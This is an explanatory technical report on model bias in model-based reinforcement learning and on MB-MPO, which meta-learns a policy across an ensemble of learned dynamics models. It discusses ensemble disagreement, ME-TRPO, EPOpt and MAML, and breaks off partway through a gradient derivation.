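# Meta-learning a policy across an ensemble of learned dynamics models as a defence against model bias

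## Learned dynamics models and the problem of model bias

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict the effects of its actions, and it practises mostly on those predictions instead of in the real world. It therefore needs less real experience, which is especially useful when that experience comes from a robot that is slow, expensive and easy to break. But the predictions are never quite right, so the agent can learn behaviour that works only in the predicted world. Researchers call this problem model bias.

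*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization* (Clavera, Rothfuss and colleagues, 2018) proposed a defence called MB-MPO. The method learns several dynamics models of the same environment and uses a meta-learning technique to train the agent to adapt quickly to any one of them. Meta-learning is the study of how to train systems that learn new tasks quickly. Whether MB-MPO protects the agent depends on how the models' predictions are wrong.

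### States, actions and rewards

The cart-pole task is a laboratory version of balancing a broom upright on the palm of a hand. A pole swings freely on a hinge attached to a cart, and a motor pushes the cart left or right along a track.

The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For the cart-pole, these are the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The *action* is whatever the agent controls, here the horizontal force on the cart. In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) used a real 0.7 kg cart and allowed a push of up to 10 newtons in either direction. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, for instance 1 if the pole is close to upright and 0 if it isn't, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many methods multiply rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of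 delay. The agent then looks ahead roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, called the *effective horizon*, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. It is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and it usually outputs probabilities, $\pi_\theta(a|s)$, so that the agent tries slightly different pushes in the same situation. If $J(\theta)$ stands for the expected return, learning means finding a θ that makes $J(\theta)$ large. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which a small change of θ raises the expected return fastest, and one can estimate it without knowing any physics:

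$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

Here τ is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and $R(\tau)$ is its return. The method runs the policy many times and makes the actions from the better runs more probable. Each update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, where α is the step size. Needing many runs is a drawback on a real cart, because someone has to stand the pole up again after it falls.

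### The model-based loop

A *dynamics model* is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. With one in hand, the agent can do its many runs on a computer. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, describe the plain form of the method, which goes round in a loop:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and store every transition (state, action, next state).
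2. Fit the dynamics model $\hat f$ to all the stored transitions, by minimising the average squared error $\|s_{t+1} - \hat f(s_t, a_t)\|^2$. The network in practice predicts the change in state, which spares it from learning to copy its input.
3. Generate imagined rollouts, meaning trajectories in which the dynamics model supplies each next state in place of the environment. Improve the policy on them until its estimated return stops rising.
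4. Return to step 1 with the improved policy.

Kurutach et al. and Clavera et al. both assume that the reward function is known, so in their setting the agent can be wrong only about the dynamics.

Learning a dynamics model can greatly reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs. In the mid-1990s conference paper *Learning From Demonstration*, Schaal compared learners on a simulated pendulum that has to swing itself up and balance. Some started from scratch, and others began with a dynamics model fitted to five successful demonstrations. The fitted model did not speed up learning when the agent practised only on the pendulum itself. When the agent also ran five "mental simulations" on its model after every trial on the pendulum, it swung up and balanced after two or three trials if it had begun with the fitted model, and even from scratch it learned much faster than before. Deisenroth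 and Rasmussen taught a real cart-pole to swing up from scratch using 17.5 seconds of experience in total, at least ten times less than any earlier method they could find for the task.

### Where the term comes from

Deisenroth and Rasmussen are also the usual source for the phrase *model bias*. They used it to explain why few people learned from scratch with model-based methods, because these methods "inherently assume" that the learned model resembles the real environment well enough. When an agent has seen only a handful of transitions, many different functions fit them. If the agent picks one and plans with it, long predictions become essentially arbitrary once they leave the region of the data, and a single predicted value doesn't show how uncertain it is. The meaning of the term has since shifted slightly from the assumption to its consequences. Clavera and colleagues describe model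 bias as a policy overfitting to the deficiencies of the model. This report uses the term for all the harm that comes from optimising a policy against a wrong dynamics model, including exploitation of the model's errors.

Concern about model bias is older than the term. Control engineers have long used the name "certainty equivalence" for the practice of treating estimates as though they were the true values. In *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015) relate their work to this background in robust and adaptive control. The 2011 paper credits several forerunners, including Schneider's *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, which doesn't use the words "model bias" but is still one of the clearest demonstrations of it.

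Schneider's task was to move a simulated cart-pole quickly to a new position without dropping the pole. A simple linear controller, which could balance the pole but not move the cart quickly, supplied 50 data points, all from gentle movements. Schneider fitted a model to them and computed the best plan as if the model were correct. The resulting controller succeeded from 12 units away but crashed from farther out, because the planned path went through pole angles and speeds far from any in the data. Schneider then planned again from the same 50 points, this time averaging over the uncertainty of each prediction. That controller succeeded from 17 units away. It was cautious at first, keeping the pole within 0.13 radians of vertical and overshooting the goal rather than braking hard, but as it gathered data from its own runs, its cost fell from 12,393 to 7,114 to 6,270 over three trials.

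Deisenroth and Rasmussen ran a similar check. PILCO's dynamics model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that returns a mean prediction and an error bar that widens away from the data. They kept the mean, discarded the error bar, and tried the swing-up again in simulation, but learning failed. The first data contained no states near the upright position, so planning had to cross a region where the model had no data, and without the error bar it treated the predictions there as reliable. Both studies kept the data the same and changed only the treatment of uncertainty, which is good evidence that the failures came from the planner's heavy reliance on the model as well as from the model's inaccuracy.

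### Why optimisation makes it worse

A dynamics model becomes, in effect, less accurate when an agent uses it to choose a policy, because the agent tends to choose policies whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose 100 policies would each earn a return of 10 on the real cart, and the model's estimates of those returns have random errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The estimates are right on average, but the agent keeps the policy with the highest estimate, and the highest of 100 such estimates is on average about 12.5. The model therefore overestimates the chosen policy's return by about 2.5 on average, even though its errors across all the policies are unbiased.

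Gradient ascent on imagined rollouts compares far more than 100 policies, and it does so by following whatever raises the predicted return. Say the model has never seen the cart near the end of the track, and wrongly predicts that a hard shove there rights a falling pole. Each update makes such shoves more likely. If the model were wrong in the other direction, and predicted a fall where there would be none, the policy would simply stay away. Flattering errors attract the policy and unflattering ones repel it. (The loop also corrects the flattering ones first, because the next batch of real data comes from exactly where the policy went. The price is a crash, and on a physical robot that may be too much.)

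This part of model bias is commonly called *model exploitation*. *RENEW* (2026) defines it as a policy finding transitions that the model misestimates and gaining high returns from them that do not carry over to the true environment. Kurutach and colleagues observed it in simulated locomotion tasks and explained why the usual remedies for overfitting are not enough. Regularisation and cross-validation help a model predict new examples like those it was trained on, but policy optimisation then steers towards a different kind, where data are scarce. Even stopping policy training early doesn't help enough if the same model is used to evaluate the policy, since it tends to repeat its mistakes.

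In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on data from one policy, then kept optimising the policy without retraining the model and measured the model's error as the policy changed. The error grew as the new policy diverged from the one that had collected the data. It grew more slowly when the model had been trained on more data, which suggests that more data also makes the model somewhat more accurate outside the region the data covers.

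A subtler mismatch, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out, is that the model is fitted to minimise prediction error, while the agent's objective is to maximise reward. The squared error counts an error in the cart's position as heavily as an equal error in the pole's angle, though only one of the two may determine whether the pole falls.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The paper proves that if the agent may vary its policy freely, even within a small region of the possible policies, every imperfect model is exploitable, apart from degenerate cases such as a model that happens to rank all policies correctly. Unless the gradients of the predicted and true returns point the same way at a given policy, some small change to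 that policy raises the predicted return and lowers the true return. The proof covers only finite sets of states and actions, so it does not apply to a cart-pole with continuous states. It also shows that a misranked pair exists without showing that a learning algorithm will find it. The size of the possible damage matters more in practice, and it depends on how far ahead the agent looks.

### How errors compound

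In an imagined rollout the model's output at one step becomes its input at the next, so a mistake stays in the trajectory. Suppose the model misjudges the pole's angle by 0.01 radians per step, a little over half a degree, always in the same direction. If the errors only add up, the prediction after 50 steps is off by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. But an upright pole is unstable: a pole that leans slightly too far falls faster. If each step also magnifies the accumulated error by 5%, the error follows $e_{t+1} = 1.05\,e_t + 0.01$, and after 50 steps it comes to

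$$0.01 \times \frac{1.05^{50} - 1}{0.05} \approx 2.1 \text{ radians},$$

or 120 degrees. The rollout may show a balanced pole where the real one hangs below the cart. In a system that damps disturbances the same arithmetic is kind. If each step shrinks the accumulated error by 5% instead, the total after 50 steps is about 0.18.

Theoretical bounds follow the same pattern. Janner and colleagues prove a bound on how far the true return can fall below the predicted one. It grows with the model's error, with the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data, and with the square of the effective horizon. The square arises, roughly, because an error can occur at any step and then affects every later step. Bhamidipaty and colleagues' bound on reversals also grows with the square of the horizon. Let δ be the largest difference between the model's next-state probabilities and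 the true ones (the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1), and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their simplified bound then limits a reversal to about 100δ at γ = 0.9 and 10,000δ at γ = 0.99. With δ = 0.001, that is 0.1 out of a possible return of 10 in the first case and 10 out of 100 in the second.

These are worst cases, and Janner and colleagues call their own analysis overly pessimistic. In practice, predicted returns are sometimes close to actual ones. *Dream-MPC* (2026) presents a method that plans by adjusting actions inside a learned model, and compares its predicted and actual returns on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that must swing itself up. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper gives two likely reasons: the prediction horizon is short, and the planner restarts from the real state at every step, which discards accumulated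 error. It adds that the learned models of other environments may be less accurate.

### Three kinds of error

The errors above add up to 0.5 radians only if they all point the same way. Independent random errors of typical size 0.01 would partly cancel, leaving about 0.07 radians after 50 steps.

*Random noise* is variation that the state and action don't determine, such as a gust of air, a slipping wheel or a jittery sensor. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen write it as a separate term w in $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) + w$, where x is the state and u the action. Even a model with a perfect f can't predict w and can only learn how large it tends to be.

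*Error from scarce data* arises because several functions fit the same observations and the agent can't tell which is right. It is large where the agent has rarely been and shrinks as the agent collects data there. Schneider points out that if the dynamics and the model are both smooth, this error, unlike noise, is strongly correlated from one step to the next. An error of 0.01 per step can therefore add up to 0.5 over 50 steps, instead of the 0.07 expected if the errors were independent. Schneider's algorithm nevertheless treats successive errors as independent, for convenience. PILCO does much the same, and Deisenroth and Rasmussen concede that this can understate the uncertainty.

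*Systematic error* remains however much data of the same kind the agent collects. It may come from the form of the model or from the measurements. Gravity tips the pole with a force proportional to the sine of its angle, which a straight line matches well near upright and badly elsewhere, so a linear model of the full swing remains wrong even after a million transitions. Measurements caused the problem when Schaal moved from simulation to a real robot arm balancing a pole. The arm did not execute commands exactly, and the camera images arrived about 120 milliseconds late. Schaal could not reliably learn a model based on the commanded accelerations, so he used a different measurement, the arm's actual acceleration, which he obtained from the camera images. In *Robot learning from demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) describe "structural modeling errors" in a pendulum swing-up on a robot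 arm. They compensated for these errors by adding a component that learned directly from the task, without a model.

Error bars on a learned model's predictions help mostly with noise and scarce data. They are little help with systematic error, because a model of the wrong form can have narrow error bars and still be wrong, and it can be most misleading where data are plentiful.

People have tried four broad responses to model bias. One is to improve the model with more data, better measurements or a more flexible function. Another is to use the model to predict fewer steps ahead, so that errors have less time to build up. A third is to prefer policies that do acceptably across the full range of the model's uncertainty, as Schneider's controller did. The last is to accept that the model will be wrong and train the policy to adapt, as Clavera and colleagues set out to do.

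## How an ensemble turns uncertainty into training tasks

A policy can learn to adapt only if it practises in environments that differ, and a robot has just one real environment. An ensemble provides variety through several learned dynamics models of that environment, which make similar predictions where the robot has plenty of experience and different ones elsewhere. Each model is one guess about how the environment works, and the policy can train in it as a separate task. Whether this prepares the policy for the real world depends on which errors the models share, because the policy never trains without those errors.

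### Making the models differ

Networks that start from the same weights and see the same data in the same order end up identical. To make their five networks differ, Clavera and colleagues give each one its own random starting weights and train it on its own random 80% of the recorded transitions. Each network also stops training at a different time, depending on its error on the other 20%, which is kept for validation. Model k, written $\hat f_{\phi_k}$ with parameters $\phi_k$, minimises the usual average squared error on its own training data.

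This is a one-step loss in which every prediction starts from a real state, so it doesn't measure how errors build up over an imagined rollout. Kurutach and colleagues tried a multi-step loss and found that it did not significantly improve the policy.

Other methods make the models differ in other ways. Kurutach and colleagues give every network the same data and vary only the initial weights and the order of the training batches. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) uses the bootstrap. For each model, it draws N transitions at random with replacement from the N recorded, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For large N, each model's sample contains about 63% of the distinct transitions. Models trained on separately drawn subsets still share much of their data. Two random 80% samples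 have, on average, 64% of all the transitions in common.

### What disagreement measures

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common formula for disagreement, the average squared distance of the K predictions from their mean:

$$u(s,a)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\hat f_{\phi_k}(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\big\|^2,\qquad \mu(s,a)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat f_{\phi_k}(s,a).$$

Disagreement between the models tends to be small where data are plentiful, because training fits every network to the same recorded outcomes. Far from the data, the loss hardly constrains the predictions, so each network's extrapolation depends on its initial weights and its subset of the data. Clavera and colleagues mapped the disagreement in a toy task where a point starts anywhere in a square and must move to the centre. Most of the data came from around the centre, where the models disagreed least.

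Disagreement between networks that each output a single prediction does not measure random noise. If gusts of wind scatter the outcomes, networks trained on enough data all predict the average outcome. To represent noise as well, Chua and colleagues have each network output a probability distribution.

The absolute size of the disagreement is hard to interpret, even when disagreement is a good guide to which predictions are worse. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses a case where an ensemble's disagreement away from its training data depends on the scale of the random initial weights. Doubling that scale quadruples the disagreement without any change in what is known about the environment. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published ensemble of five models for a four-legged robot. Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation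 of 0.90 over 100-step predictions, but even one step ahead, the squared error was 174 times what the spread implied.

### Shared and individual error

Part of this shortfall has a simple explanation. Suppose the true next state is $s'$ and model k predicts $s' + e_k$. Split the error into two parts:

$$e_k = b + d_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^K d_k = 0.$$

The shared error b is the average error of the ensemble for that state and action, and $d_k$ is the individual error of model k. The mean prediction is $s' + b$. Subtracting it from model k's prediction leaves only $d_k$, so

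$$u = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \big\|(s'+b+d_k)-(s'+b)\big\|^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\|d_k\|^2 .$$

The shared error has dropped out. It does remain in the models' average squared error:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\|e_k\|^2=\|b\|^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\|d_k\|^2 .$$

The cross term, $2b\cdot\sum_k d_k/K$, is zero because the $d_k$ sum to zero. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits an equivalent identity to Krogh and Vedelsby (1995) and notes that the spread term does not depend on the true answer.

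Suppose a running robot will really move at 2.0 metres per second, and five models predict 2.45, 2.45, 2.50, 2.55 and 2.55. Their mean is 2.50, so they share an error of 0.5, and each prediction is within 0.05 of the mean. The average squared error is 0.252, of which disagreement accounts for 0.002, less than 1%. Anyone who read the spread as an error bar would expect an error of about 0.045 metres per second, but the actual error would be about eleven times as large. Five models scattered in the same way around the correct speed would disagree by the same amount. Adding more models of the same kind wouldn't help, because averaging cancels individual errors but not the shared one.

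Comparing predictions with real outcomes reveals b, but only for states the agent has already visited. During an imagined rollout, there are no real outcomes to compare with.

### Where shared error comes from

Networks in an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction partly because they share training data and fit it in similar ways. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly at one end. Regularisation, which favours smoother functions, kept the networks from following the oscillations, and they agreed closely on the wrong curve. The researchers then trained networks on 20 freshly drawn datasets. These networks' predictions varied more than those within the ten-member ensemble, because networks trained on the same dataset are all affected by its chance features. Bootstrapped ensembles still understated the variation, since resampling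 only reuses existing observations.

Models with the same architecture can also share errors. Five linear models of a full pole swing, for example, will all be wrong in much the same way. *JUCAL* (2026) argues that error caused by too restricted a class of models stops being a problem once the models are expressive enough. Jiménez and colleagues accept this for large neural networks, but argue that finite data and regularisation still bias them. Some designs add to the problem by building the models from common parts. The robot models that Singh tested share 89% of their parameters. In Singh's own rebuilt versions, the squared error one step ahead was 7.6 times what the spread implied for models with a common core and 2.6 times for models trained separately, though both figures come from only four test trajectories.

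Missing state variables can be worse, because neither more data nor larger networks can make up for them. Kurutach and colleagues left out contact information for four of their six simulated robots, so the models had no direct input showing whether a foot was touching the ground. If the same recorded state leads to a push-off when the foot is down and to free fall when it isn't, the squared loss pushes every network towards the same prediction between the two, which is wrong in both cases.

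Models may also fail to use information that is present in their input. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) studied three models that predict, from camera images, how a T-shaped block moves when a robot pushes it. In familiar conditions, disagreement between the models tracked their one-step prediction error fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56. When the simulated floor was made slippery, the error rose to 2.79 times its previous level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its previous level. A change of lighting, which altered nothing physical, raised disagreement by 13%. The block's past motion would have revealed the new friction, but the models had barely learned to use it. With only one level of friction in the training data, the current image and the push were nearly enough to predict the next image. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble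 would help, though they tested only one task and three lightly trained models.

The proportion of error that models share differs from case to case. In an unrelated field, *Wrong Together* (2026) studied models that simulate human users and found that 58% of the variance of their errors was common to all the models.

### Three objectives for one ensemble

Let $J_k(\theta)$ be the expected return of policy θ in model k. The same five models can then define quite different training problems:

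- **Best average return:** maximise $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k J_k(\theta)$.
- **Best return on the worst models:** maximise the average of $J_k(\theta)$ over only those models in which the policy does worst.
- **Best return after adaptation:** maximise $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k J_k(\theta'_k)$, where $\theta'_k=\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta J_k(\theta)$ is the policy after one gradient step on model k.

Suppose policy A earns 100 in four of the models and 0 in the fifth, while policy B earns 70 in all five. A has the higher average, 80 against 70, but B earns more in its worst model. Policy C earns 60 in every model but rises to 90 in each after one gradient step. If A and B gain little from such a step, C is the best policy under the adaptation objective, though not under the other two.

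All three objectives use returns calculated inside the models. If every model overpredicts speed by 0.5, every term in those returns overstates speed by 0.5 too, and changing the objective does not remove the error.

### Training for the average: ME-TRPO

Kurutach and colleagues' method, ME-TRPO, trains one policy on the whole ensemble without an adaptation step.

1. Run the policy in the real environment for 3,000 time steps, or 6,000 for a simulated humanoid, with extra randomness in its actions and parameters so that the data vary.
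2. Train every model on the data gathered so far, keeping a third aside for validation.
3. Generate 50,000 steps of imagined rollouts. At each step, pick one model at random to predict the next state.
4. Update the policy with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy can change in one update.
5. After every five updates, estimate the policy's return in each model separately. Carry on while more than 70% of the models show an improvement. If the policy keeps failing this check for 25 updates, go back to step 1.

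Step 3 chooses a model at random for each step of the episode, so the objective differs slightly from a plain average of the $J_k$, which would require keeping the same model for a whole episode. Kurutach and colleagues tried keeping the same model, with an ensemble of five, and found that the policy could still overfit to one or more of them. Switching at every step was the most reliable method across their tasks, probably because a policy can't build a long plan on one model's mistake if another model may predict the next step. The policy also overfit when they used the mean or median prediction, and its performance on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, declined later in training. Chua and colleagues compared switching at every step with keeping the same model in a method that replans after every real step, and found little difference.

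Kurutach and colleagues also ran their method with a single model on a simulated swimming robot. During each round of policy training, the predicted return rose while the real return fell, which is direct evidence of model exploitation. When they compared ensembles of 1, 5, 10 and 20 models, performance kept improving as the number grew, most clearly on the half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant", whose dynamics are harder to learn. Across six simulated robots, the full method matched leading model-free methods with roughly a hundredth of the real data.

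In the same experiments, the researchers also replaced the 70% rule with a perfect check, which stopped training according to the policy's return in the real environment. Somewhat unexpectedly, this was not the best rule. It was too cautious and left the policy little room to explore, which made the models poorer. Some exploitation of the models is therefore useful in simulation, where a fall does no damage.

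Random switching protects the policy against errors in individual models, because a trick that works in one model tends to fail in the next. It doesn't protect against errors the models share, because a trick that relies on b works in all of them, passes the 70% check and fails only in the real environment.

### Training for the worst cases: EPOpt

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trains a policy for the least favourable part of an ensemble. Its models are copies of a physics simulator with different settings, not learned networks. For the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the settings are torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. Torso mass, for example, varies around 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, between limits of 3 and 9.

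The objective is the *conditional value at risk*, the average outcome within the worst fraction ε of cases. If p stands for one combination of settings and $J_p(\theta)$ for the policy's return under it, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_p\big[J_p(\theta)\,\big|\,J_p(\theta)\le y\big],\qquad \text{where } P\big(J_p(\theta)\le y\big)=\varepsilon .$$

At ε = 1 this is the ordinary average over all the settings. As ε approaches 0 it approaches the single worst case.

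In each iteration, EPOpt draws 240 combinations of settings and runs the policy once in each. It ranks the 240 returns, keeps the lowest fraction ε (24 episodes if ε = 0.1) and updates the policy with TRPO on those. Starting with a small ε made learning unstable, because most of the training episodes were failures and few were good enough to learn from. The researchers therefore trained with ε = 1 for the first 100 iterations of their comparison and with the smaller value for the next 100. A run may also score badly because of an unlucky start, so the 24 episodes may not come from the 24 worst combinations.

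Policies trained with ordinary TRPO on a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 often fell over when the mass was only slightly different. The EPOpt policy hopped successfully at almost every mass tested. In a second experiment, Rajeswaran and colleagues deliberately gave all the training models the same error by fixing the mass at 6, varying only the other three settings, and testing the policy on other masses. The policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when mass had varied in training. Variation in one part of the dynamics can therefore give some protection against a shared error in another, at least when both call for similar precautions.

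EPOpt can also adapt to real data by shifting its ensemble and retraining the policy. After each real episode, it gives more weight to the settings that would make the observed movements likely, then trains the policy again. In a test on a hopper whose mass and friction were far from the initial guesses, five episodes were enough for a policy that mostly kept the hopper upright, and eleven for a good one. TRPO from scratch would have needed more than 20,000 episodes.

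### Are robust policies too cautious?

Clavera and colleagues object that policies trained to do well across all the models "tend to be over-conservative", and they cite EPOpt as an example. The worry is reasonable, and Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as a trade-off in which a robust policy may give up performance in many environments to avoid failing in a few. Rajeswaran and colleagues had already measured this trade-off on the hopper by testing policies on a grid of different settings.

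| Training objective | Mean return | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1,710 | 414 | 1,323 | 3,272 |
| Average of all models (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 | 3,604 |
| Worst 10% (ε = 0.1) | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 | 3,396 |
| Worst 5% (ε = 0.05) | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 | 3,083 |

Training on the worst 10% (ε = 0.1) lowers the mean return by 5% and more than doubles the 10th percentile, which is a good trade for a robot that breaks when it falls. Training on the worst 5% (ε = 0.05) lowers the mean by another 6% and also lowers the 10th percentile. Only the extreme tail improves, with the 5th percentile rising slightly from 1,618 to 1,662. Over-caution is therefore a real problem at ε = 0.05, but the evidence for it at ε = 0.1 is weak.

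Packer and colleagues tested EPOpt independently, with mixed results. They combined it with PPO, another policy-gradient method, on six tasks. When the test settings came from the same range as the training settings, the success rate was 85%, against 71% for PPO alone. On unfamiliar settings it was 59%, against 48%. The gains came from the three tasks with continuous forces, and on the other three EPOpt did worse than PPO. With a different learning algorithm, A2C, EPOpt mostly failed to learn, and success on familiar settings fell from 77% to 8%. This failure is weak evidence about caution. The success rate is also a lenient test of caution, since a robot that walks the required 20 metres slowly counts as much as one that runs.

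Both studies varied physical settings such as mass and friction, and one way of moving can often work across the whole range. The objection is stronger when different models require opposite actions. Suppose half the ensemble predicts a reward of 10 for a push to the right and -10 for a push to the left, while the other half predicts the reverse. The current state doesn't show which half is correct, so a policy based only on that state averages 0 across the ensemble, however it mixes the two pushes. Its best worst-case return is also 0, which it can get by pushing each way half the time. A policy that adapts could get close to 10 in every model if one gradient step is enough to determine which way to push.

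## How MB-MPO trains a policy to adapt

A single gradient step usually changes a policy only slightly. The starting parameters must be trained so that one step makes a real difference in each of several dynamics models. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced a general method for this, MAML, which MB-MPO applies to an ensemble.

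### MAML

The "model" in MAML's name is the network being trained, not a dynamics model. The method is "agnostic" because it works with any network that learns by gradient descent, and Finn and colleagues used it for regression, image classification and reinforcement learning.

MAML needs a collection of related tasks, such as finding the way out of many different mazes. Each task i has a loss $L_i(\theta)$, which is low when the network does well. Ordinary training on all the tasks would minimise the sum of the $L_i(\theta)$. MAML instead minimises the losses that remain after one gradient step on each task:

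$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)\big).$$

The search is over the starting parameters θ, but the score depends only on the adapted parameters. A starting policy that does badly in every maze can still be a good solution if a little experience of any one maze is enough for it to do well there. Finn and colleagues describe this as a search for parameters sensitive to the task, so that a small change in the right direction greatly reduces the loss.

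In reinforcement learning, the loss is the negative of the return. MAML runs the current policy for a few episodes in a task, takes a policy-gradient step, and runs the adapted policy in the same task to measure its return. It needs fresh episodes after the step because a standard policy-gradient estimate is valid only for the policy that produced the data. MAML then uses the results from all the tasks to update θ.

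Other researchers had trained recurrent networks to adapt to a new task by storing experience in memory, without changing their weights. MAML adds no memory or extra parameters. It adapts by ordinary gradient steps, so a user can take more if one isn't enough.

### Dynamics models as tasks

In earlier work on meta-learning, tasks typically differed in their reward. Clavera and colleagues kept the reward the same and let the dynamics vary. Each of their K tasks uses the same states, actions, reward function and starting conditions, but a different learned model $\hat f_{\phi_k}$ supplies the next state. The objective is the "best return after adaptation" from the previous section:

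$$\max_\theta\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k(\theta'_k),\qquad \theta'_k=\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta J_k(\theta).$$

With α = 0, the policy never adapts, and the objective becomes the average return over the models. Clavera and colleagues therefore call ME-TRPO an edge case of their method. The match is only approximate, because ME-TRPO switches between models at every step of an imagined rollout, while MB-MPO uses one model for the whole rollout. Adaptation requires a single model per rollout, because a rollout that mixed all five would not identify which one the policy was in.

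The algorithm starts with random weights for the policy and the models, and then repeats the following steps.

1. **Collect real data.** Run the adapted policies $\theta'_1,\dots,\theta'_K$ in the real environment and add the transitions to everything gathered so far. In the first round, before any adapted policies exist, a controller that picks actions at random does this job. Each round yields 4,000 transitions, or 20 episodes of 200 steps.
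2. **Fit the models.** Train all five networks on the stored data, starting from their weights in the previous round.
3. **Imagine rollouts before adaptation.** Run the pre-update policy θ in each model k.
4. **Take the inner step.** Use those rollouts to estimate $\nabla J_k(\theta)$ and compute $\theta'_k=\theta+\alpha\nabla J_k(\theta)$, with α = 0.001. This gives five adapted policies, one for each model.
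5. **Imagine rollouts after adaptation.** Run each adapted policy in the model it has adapted to.
6. **Take the outer step.** Use the new rollouts to improve the starting policy:
$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\beta\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta J_k(\theta'_k).$$

The algorithm repeats steps 3 to 6 for 30 outer steps before it goes back to the real environment. Policy training uses 100,000 imagined transitions per iteration. When the policy does well enough in the real environment, training stops and the algorithm returns θ.

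Clavera and colleagues' pseudocode has a minus sign in the outer step. This must be a mistake, because $J_k$ is a return, and subtracting its gradient would make the adapted policies worse. The sign may have come from Finn and colleagues' pseudocode, where it is correct because their algorithm minimises a loss.

The inner step is a plain policy-gradient step, but the outer step uses TRPO, so β is not a fixed step size. TRPO sets the length of each update by limiting the KL divergence between the old and new policies to 0.01. (KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.) TRPO also needs second derivatives for this, which would be slow to compute exactly on top of MAML's, so Clavera and colleagues approximate them from gradients at nearby parameter values, as Finn and colleagues had suggested.

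The policy is a network with two hidden layers of 32 units that outputs the mean of a normal distribution over actions. Training also adjusts the distribution's spread, which usually shrinks over time. This is one reason not to take too many outer steps between visits to the real environment. With 60 steps instead of 30, the policy could settle too early on mediocre behaviour, perhaps because it had stopped trying different actions before the models became accurate.

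The inner step adapts the policy only to imagined rollouts, so none of the six steps adapts it to real data. The adapted policies enter the real environment only to collect transitions for the models. All the returns that Clavera and colleagues report come from the pre-update policy. Their experiments therefore use MB-MPO only to train a policy, with no adaptation at test time, although a user could add a gradient step on real data afterwards.

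### The outer gradient

To improve θ, the algorithm has to know how the return after adaptation depends on the parameters before adaptation. Suppose θ changes by a small vector δ. The adapted parameters then change for two reasons: the inner step starts from a different place, which contributes δ, and the gradient there is different, which contributes $\alpha\nabla^2J_k(\theta)\,\delta$. The matrix $\nabla^2J_k(\theta)$, known as the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the return and describes how the gradient varies from place to place. By the chain rule,

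$$\nabla_\theta\, J_k(\theta'_k)=\big(I+\alpha\nabla^2J_k(\theta)\big)\,\nabla J_k(\theta'_k),$$

where I is the identity matrix and the last factor is the ordinary policy gradient at the adapted parameters. If θ is a single number, the bracket is just $1+\alpha J''_k(\theta)$. Take α = 0.001 and a second derivative of −200, as near the top of a steep hill. The bracket is then 0.8, so if θ moves by 1, the adapted parameter moves by only 0.8, because the inner step pulls it part of the way back towards the top.

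Finn and colleagues call this calculation a gradient through a gradient. A program never has to write out the whole Hessian, which for a policy with 2,000 parameters would have four million entries. It needs only the product of the Hessian with one vector, which standard software can compute directly, as *Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) describes. First-order MAML takes less computation because it leaves the Hessian out and uses $\nabla J_k(\theta'_k)$ alone.

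### Why sampling makes it hard

In image classification the training data stay the same when the parameters change. In reinforcement learning the policy produces its own data, so changing θ changes which trajectories occur. Let $R(\tau)$ be the return of trajectory τ, and let $g(\tau)=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$, known as the score of the trajectory. The policy gradient is $\mathbb{E}[R\,g]$, and differentiating again gives

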